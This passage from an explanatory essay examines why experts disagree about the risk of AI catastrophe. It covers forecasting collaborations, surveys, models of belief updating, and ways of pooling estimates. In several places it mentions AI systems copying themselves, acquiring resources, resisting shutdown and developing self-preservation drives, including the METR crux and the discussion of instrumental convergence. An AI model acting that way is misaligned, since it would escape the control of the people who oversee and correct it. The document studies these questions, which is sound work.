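Little of the small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 more strongly than those three had expected. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, although their median rose.

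Such small changes in belief are common when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in these collaborations, about 34 per cent said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and about 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups didn't understand each other, they disagreed about what would happen by 2030, they disagreed about what would happen later, or they had different worldviews.

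### Do the groups understand each other?

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. For example, the concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought AI companies had reasons to be careless.

This is fairly good evidence that simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

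### Would events before 2030 settle it?

If the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, their estimates would soon converge as events unfolded. To test this, the participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

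The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and resist shutdown outside a controlled test. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the forecasts of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
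| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found the abilities, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, the gap would narrow. Averaging Blake's and Yael's forecasts on a scale of odds gives a 22.2 per cent chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is

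0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is only one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and get a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent of the gap.

So learning the answer to one near-term question would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But this barely affects the expected gap, because the same sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 per cent chance. Several surprises before 2030 might together have a larger effect, but the organisers never asked how people would respond to that.

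Sceptics also have an arithmetical reason to expect small changes. A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If the forecaster now says 0.1 per cent, the chance that they will later say 1 per cent or more can't exceed 10 per cent.

Progress in mathematics and programming was unlikely to settle the disagreement about catastrophe. The median sceptic gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's median, and a 70 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in coding. Yet neither result would have changed the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. AI's later success in research mathematics therefore gives that sceptic little reason to become more worried.

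Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people want, would halve their estimates. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to be treating a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence than trying to fit in.

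### What happens after AI becomes very capable?

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, so that forecast can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Sceptics expected AI to take far longer to greatly surpass people in everything that matters, partly because they thought it would also need physical abilities and that some tasks would still require people. They also thought AI was less likely to develop goals leading to human extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to warnings.

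The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. Many sceptics therefore weren't confident that AI would turn out well. But the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it's unclear how much each change narrowed the gap.

### Starting points and reference classes

The groups also started from different reference classes, the sets of past cases people use to judge a new one. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out.

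These choices also affected which outcome each group thought needed a special explanation. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and one concerned participant replied that many would have to go right for it to survive. Either outcome looks unlikely when you multiply the probabilities of all the steps it requires, so the calculation can't show which one to treat as the default.

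People who respond to evidence in the same way can still disagree because they started with different probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 25 per cent, and both then see evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying their odds by ten takes the first person to about 1 per cent and the second to 77 per cent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 to 76 percentage points. To reach even odds, the first person would need evidence that is about 1,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, rather than ten times.

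The evidence that reference classes matter comes mainly from what participants said about their own reasoning. Nobody assigned people different reference classes and measured the effect. Someone might form an opinion for other reasons and then choose a comparison that supports it.

### Theory and observation

Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on them. Their conditional forecasts support this explanation. For example, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 2 per cent if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The median sceptic would respond much more to a demonstration of dangerous abilities.

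But the groups may have differed partly in whom they trusted. The concerned team would choose the experts who judged whether the theoretical solution worked. A sceptic who was usually persuaded by theory would still ignore the verdict if they distrusted those experts.

This cause is better supported than the choice of reference class, because it affected what people said they would do with new information. But the study involved only 22 people, whom the organisers picked for their strong disagreement, so it can't show how common these habits of thought are among experts in general.

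### Unequal knowledge

Severin Field tested whether people who worry less about AI also know less about the arguments for worrying. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received about 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

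Field asked experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, its owners could always switch it off, and others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. Experts who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

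Some 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.)

People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

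But the worry may come first and lead people to read about AI safety. Safety researchers may account for much of the pattern, since they know the vocabulary and chose to work on the danger. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was also only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the results weren't strong enough to show that any text had an effect. The 2023 collaboration was a stronger test than a few minutes' reading, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and they still barely changed their views. Unequal knowledge may explain some of the differences among AI researchers, but it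 can't explain why well-prepared people still disagree.

The safety researchers also knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the others. They were the only group that leaned, on average, towards agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI, scoring 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. In this sample, confidence in current methods was associated with fear of catastrophe, although neither implies the other.

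### Where arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026, first appeared December 2025) looked for the same causes in public arguments. They studied the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that has featured both optimists and pessimists about AI.

Researchers used language models to break down what each guest said about AI's risks into premises and conclusions. The models labelled each premise as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unstated. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent for one person to hold.

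For each conflicting pair, the models identified contradictory premises and which contradictions would disappear if another were resolved. Koçak and colleagues call the rest "roots". The table shows the average make-up of the pairs. The figures for definitions were calculated from the other rows.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
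| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. LeCun also points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that there would be no second chance after extinction.

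The arguments also show a split much like the one in Field's survey. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for people. Optimists often replied that AI lacks the drives to harm people because engineers design it, whereas human drives evolved. But their most common argument was about capability: nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Optimists can therefore reach the same conclusion by answering either of the two questions in the first table.

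Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. But the results describe the reasons podcast guests give for their beliefs, which may differ from their actual reasons. Guests may also leave their values unstated, although the method tries to recover them. The method can detect disagreement about values when guests express it, since it found more in arguments over AI companions, where value disagreements made up about a third of all contradictions.

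### Definitions

Different definitions of AGI or catastrophe explain only some of the disagreement. The surveys in the previous section show that a change of wording can move forecasts by decades, but the participants in the 2023 collaboration all used the same long definition of existential catastrophe and remained far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by people, makes the same point about definitions and notes that colleagues with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.

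### Money and reputation

People on every side accuse others of saying what suits them. Companies that expect AGI soon need investors to believe them, and the RAND report points out that their forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. Fear of rivals, more than confidence in its own forecast, may also lead a company to spend billions. Warnings of danger can make a product sound powerful, or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

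Sceptics and safety researchers have interests too. LeCun founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Marcus is well known for criticising the current approach. Many safety researchers depend on funding from foundations that consider the danger from AI serious. Open Philanthropy and an AI safety fellowship also funded two of the studies on disagreement cited above.

These interests are real, but how much they change anyone's opinion is mostly conjecture. People choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so a difference of opinion between company staff and academics wouldn't show that money caused it. The small industry group in Field's survey also disagreed more strongly than the academics did with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which would be surprising if financial interest alone shaped their views. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that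 he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that employment can affect what people say in public even when it doesn't change what they think.

A better test would follow the same people as they change jobs or sell their shares, and compare their private forecasts before and after. The 2023 collaboration didn't do this, but its report left out participants' names and the organisers paid both groups by the hour. The two groups still disagreed by more than a hundredfold, so public reputation and company profits are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

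## Is the disagreement itself evidence?

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI might still hope to learn something from the experts' disagreement. Some people think a real danger would have convinced everyone by now, while others think a field this divided must be dangerous.

The likelihood ratio, used earlier for errors, can also test such claims. Disagreement among experts favours one hypothesis over another only if that disagreement is more likely when the first is true. If experts would be just as divided either way, their disagreement is not evidence for either hypothesis.

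### Three lessons people draw

Consensus can take a long time even when the evidence is good. This weakens an argument sceptics sometimes make, that good arguments for a coming catastrophe would have produced a consensus. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. The writer compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though some of them are true. Such rules make science slow, but they help people who start with different opinions eventually agree.

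Arrhenius is a hand-picked example, and many speculative arguments that never won a consensus were simply wrong. Lasting disagreement may therefore be slightly more probable if the danger isn't real. Suppose the probability of lasting disagreement is 95 per cent if the danger isn't real and 80 per cent if it is. Someone who had put the danger at 10 per cent should then lower their estimate to 8.6 per cent. The argument also works in the other direction, because good arguments that AI is safe haven't produced a consensus either.

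Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the disagreement as a warning in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that experts in a mature technical field rarely disagree this much about how a machine works, so AI must be an immature field. AI developers grow their systems through training, so they can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. The field's immaturity is therefore not reassuring in the way it usually would be. Physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, for example, were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb.

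Experts are more likely to be this deeply divided in an immature field than in a mature one. It is less clear that they are more likely to be divided if AI is dangerous. Part of the dispute is about how companies and governments will behave, and experts in old fields such as economics disagree about such questions too. The worrying part of the argument is that developers don't understand their systems, which would be just as worrying if all the experts agreed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and tell readers to evaluate the arguments.

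A third response to the disagreement is to be very uncertain. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral student working on the subject, gives a 5 to 95 per cent chance that AI will reach human level at tasks such as planning and research within 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1 to 95 per cent chance of a permanent catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 0.005 to 90 per cent chance of both.

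Experts who share decisive evidence seldom stay divided, so their disagreement is good evidence that the public evidence isn't decisive, and a reason to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a 20 per cent estimate of the risk is correct must put the risk at 2 per cent or more (0.1 × 20), even if they think it is otherwise zero. Someone who gives the sceptics a 10 per cent chance of being right can't go much above 90 per cent. Between these limits, the disagreement doesn't favour any particular number, including 50 per cent.

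### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem that seems to imply rational experts shouldn't disagree. It applies to two people with the same prior, which is the set of probabilities they would hold before receiving any private information. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

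One of his examples is a coin with an unknown bias, where every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. Anna tosses it once and gets heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Ben also tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But three heads and one tail would also have given Anna 2/3. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, they may need to exchange revised probabilities several times before they agree.

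Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. In a version with numbers, someone draws a whole number from 1 to 4 at random, and Anna and Ben each work out the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Anna learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Anna's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Ben can't be sure that Anna knows his, because the number might be 3, in which case she couldn't rule out 4.

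Now suppose Ben announces his estimate of 1/3, which tells Anna that the number isn't 4. She already knew that, so she announces 1/2 as before. If the number had been 3, she would now have said 0, so her unchanged estimate lets Ben rule out 3 and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. Anna's probability must be the same in every situation that the common knowledge leaves open, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability that follows from the shared prior and the common knowledge alone is an average of Anna's probabilities across those situations, so it equals hers. It equals Ben's for the same reason, so Anna's and Ben's probabilities are equal.

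People who disagree about AI don't meet these conditions. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants, the two groups started from different reference classes, which is much like having different priors. They also doubted each other's judgement. Aumann noted that people who respect one another may still suspect each other of systematic bias, which could explain why real people keep disagreeing. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists further implicit assumptions in the proof, such as common knowledge of which prior the two people share and how each updates it.

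The theorem can still help explain why the groups disagreed. If they had differed only in what they knew, eight weeks of discussion should have brought them much closer together. They stayed more than a hundredfold apart, which is evidence of different priors or a lack of trust, but it doesn't show which group had the better prior.

### Should experts meet in the middle?

Philosophers have asked what someone should do after finding that an epistemic peer, a person about as well informed and reliable on the question as they are, disagrees with them. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. In past disagreements, the two have been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

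Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general rule of this kind, called the equal weight view. Suppose that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70 per cent confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would then have evidence that you are the better judge, although nobody has checked the results. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes that you should have given your friend's opinion the same weight as your own.

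Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He grants that it seems right for two equally reliable thermometers that show 68 and 72 degrees. But the readings may be the only evidence about the temperature, whereas experts have also seen the evidence behind their opinions. Kelly argues that this original evidence still counts after the disagreement comes to light. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent, and one expert says 20 while the other carelessly says 80. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50 per cent. Under Kelly's view, the first expert can stay closer to 20 because that expert judged the evidence correctly.

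Experts have no independent way to check which of them judged the evidence correctly, and one who judged it carelessly may feel just as sure as one who was careful. So Kelly's view is more convincing as an account of what the evidence supports than as a method for finding out who is right. The equal weight view has an awkward consequence too, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Some philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it.

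Elga doesn't think his view forces people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about rights, souls and the treatment of dying infants. A friend who thinks the other is wrong about most of these has a reason not to count her as a peer on abortion. People who disagree about AI similarly disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own and how well society will respond to warnings. But both sides can use this reasoning to dismiss each other. It also isn't obvious why ten related disagreements should be evidence that your friend is the worse judge if one disagreement isn't.

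Some experts adjust their estimates to account for other people's views. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent. In 2024 he explained that he usually gives 10 to 20 per cent, to take account of people who think the risk is lower. A survey that recorded only the lower figure would include other people's opinions as part of his, so that figure is less useful as an independent estimate.

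### How a novice can choose

Outsiders have a different problem, because they may have no opinion of their own to weigh against the experts'. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts.

| Evidence | How it applies to the dispute about AI |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A novice can't check every technical claim, but can see who answers the other side's main objections |
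| Agreement from other experts | It counts for more if they reached their opinions independently |
| Credentials and the opinions of people who assess experts | Winners of the same top prize disagree |
| Interests and biases | Both sides have them |
| Track records | They exist for forecasts of test scores, but not for forecasts of catastrophe |

Goldman thought experts' track records could be especially useful, because a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. In AI, track records can help a novice choose whom to trust about what systems will be able to do next year.

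*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* adds another useful sign, experts' concessions to their opponents. Its writer thought many sceptics accepted much of what the worried side claims. Such concessions are strong evidence because people seldom help the other side's case without a good reason. In the 2023 collaboration, for example, even the sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. A novice can rely on that forecast more than on either group's estimate of catastrophe.

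### Many opinions can count as few

How strongly experts' agreement supports their answer depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If all ten independently say yes, each answer multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.7/0.3. Starting from even odds, the result is about 4,800 to 1. But if nine of them repeat what the first one said, the odds are only about 2.3 to 1. Elga also requires independence when he says that 99 peers who disagree with you should overwhelm your own opinion.

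Most experts fall between these extremes because they share teachers, papers and assumptions. If any two of n estimates have errors with correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about 4.8 independent ones. A thousand are worth just under five, so surveying more people of the same kind hardly helps.

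Language models provide the most extreme example so far. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with those of researchers who answered the same question.

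| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 per cent of the models' answers. Longer reasoning hardly changed their estimates, but it raised the upper end of the range given as plausible. Newer models' estimates were closer together, but no higher on average.

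This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the survey question and published answers to it. Eighteen per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also use similar methods to shape how their models answer sensitive questions. The models would probably have answered about 10 per cent whether the true risk was 1 per cent or 40 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

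More expensive models gave higher estimates, which is harder to explain by the copying of published estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens to 13.2 per cent at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough measure of capability and considers whether capable models might have some information about their own abilities. He doesn't claim to have shown this, because expensive models may also differ in their training text or post-training. A better test would be to remove published estimates from the training text and check whether the pattern remains.

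The models' agreement could also spread. If people ask a chatbot about the risk before answering a survey, their answers will partly reflect what the chatbot told them. Later models may then train on the survey results.

### Pooling 0.12 and 20 per cent

The 2023 collaboration ended with the median sceptic putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant putting it at 20. The simplest way to combine these is to average them:

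(0.12 + 20) / 2 ≈ 10 per cent

Another way is to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the concerned group, so

pooled odds = √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 per cent, roughly a sixth of the ordinary average.

The ordinary average is right if one of the groups has the correct view of the world and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent. The geometric average suits people who have read the same evidence but misjudged its strength in different directions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. With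 two possible outcomes and equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric average of the odds.

If the experts had independent evidence, it would be right to combine their evidence instead of averaging their conclusions. The answer would then depend on what they believed before they saw the evidence.

| Assumption | Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| One group is right, and each is equally likely to be | Ordinary average | 10% |
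| Both judged the same evidence, with errors in different directions | Geometric average of odds | 1.7% |
| Independent evidence, and both groups started from 50% | Combine the evidence | 0.03% |
| Independent evidence, and both groups started from 1% | Combine the evidence | 2.9% |

The third result is lower than either group's estimate. If both groups started at 50 per cent, even the concerned group's evidence must have counted against catastrophe, because it lowered their estimate to 20 per cent. But the two groups had discussed the same arguments for weeks, so neither of the last two rows applies to them.

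Geometric averaging is convenient because it gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before pooling or someone updates the pooled figure afterwards. Suppose both groups consider some new evidence ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric result is then 14.8 per cent in either order. The ordinary average gives 36 per cent if the groups update first and 53 per cent if someone updates the average afterwards. To make these two figures agree, one must also give the concerned group more weight after the evidence appears, because it had thought that evidence more likely. This reweighting is reasonable if the question is which group is right, but an average with fixed weights omits it.

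Each method is sensitive to a different kind of extreme opinion. If the sceptics had said 0.00012 per cent, a thousandth of their actual estimate, the ordinary average would still be 10 per cent, but the geometric average would fall to 0.05 per cent. The geometric average therefore depends heavily on very small probabilities, which people are especially bad at stating, as the experiment with lightning and "1 in X" answers showed.

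In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate them. He puts the risk from AI at about 1.6 per cent. For many decisions, though, high values should dominate. If a building has a 10 per cent chance of being structurally unsound, that possibility accounts for most of the risk of collapse and should decide whether people go in.

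The ordinary average is better justified for this dispute, because the groups differed more in their whole view of the world than in how they measured one quantity. But the groups shouldn't get equal weight. The organisers made them the same size, so their equal numbers don't show that the two views are equally credible. A reader who gave the concerned group only an 8 per cent chance of being right would also get 1.7 per cent from a weighted ordinary average. Using the geometric average therefore has about the same effect as choosing that weight, except that the reader doesn't have to defend the weight.

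### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with their own judgements, which differ enormously.

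A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first has the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks a thousandfold without anyone noticing. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to become forecasters of AI risk.

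Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them reasons, and that "experts feel that the risk is 10 per cent" isn't much of a reason. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. A policy that suits a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss reasons forecasts might be too high, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. That is a defensible principle of government, but it doesn't make a low estimate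 more accurate than a high one.

Defenders of forecasting also point out that policymakers who avoid numbers still make estimates. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, but one too vague to check.

The Planned Obsolescence post expresses much more worry about catastrophe than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it sympathises with their wish for a high standard of evidence. It argues that if governments relaxed that standard, the result would more likely be bans on vaccines than careful regulation of AI. But AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. A government that waits for evidence as strong as the evidence linking tobacco to lung cancer may wait too long.

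The case against relying on a single number is strong, because nobody can justify choosing 5 per cent over 10 or show from past performance that either is right. But that doesn't mean governments should act as if the risk were zero.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn suggests replacing the single probability with separate statements about evidence and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence that a star will come up, which he calls belief, is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

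Lohn applies this to AI with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. A forecast of 25 per cent could therefore come from someone with little ignorance or someone with a lot.

| What the expert means | C | N | I | Plausibility (C + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
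| "I know the odds, and they are one in four" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "I know almost nothing, and a quarter of what I know favours catastrophe" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Two groups could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is while their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. In Lohn's example, both groups have a belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe, but the sceptics have much more evidence against it, while the concerned group is almost entirely ignorant. They would then disagree about how strong the case for safety is. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

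The two questions are worth asking, but the arithmetic behind them still requires judgement. In the second row of the table, splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a probability of about 50 per cent instead of 25. The result also depends on the rule used to combine experts' views. Lohn considers two independent experts who assign 15 and 20 per cent of their belief to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives catastrophe a combined plausibility of 4 per cent, and another, which treats the experts' conflict as ignorance, gives 32. Lohn acknowledges this problem, and also that experts have had less practice stating belief and plausibility than probabilities.

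### When the disagreement matters for a decision

A government needs to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular precaution. If it can measure costs and harms on the same scale, a precaution is worth its cost when

probability of catastrophe > cost / (harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.01 per cent as much as the catastrophe would. It is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. The median sceptic puts that probability at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant puts it at 20 per cent, so both should support the precaution without needing to settle who is right.

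If the same precaution cost 0.5 per cent as much as the catastrophe, the threshold would be 5 per cent. The sceptic would reject it and the concerned participant would support it. The ordinary average of 10 per cent is above the threshold and the geometric average of 1.7 per cent is below it, so the choice of pooling method would decide the policy.

The calculation also assumes that people agree about the precaution's effect. If restricting AI development would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, restrictions would fail this test however likely a catastrophe is.
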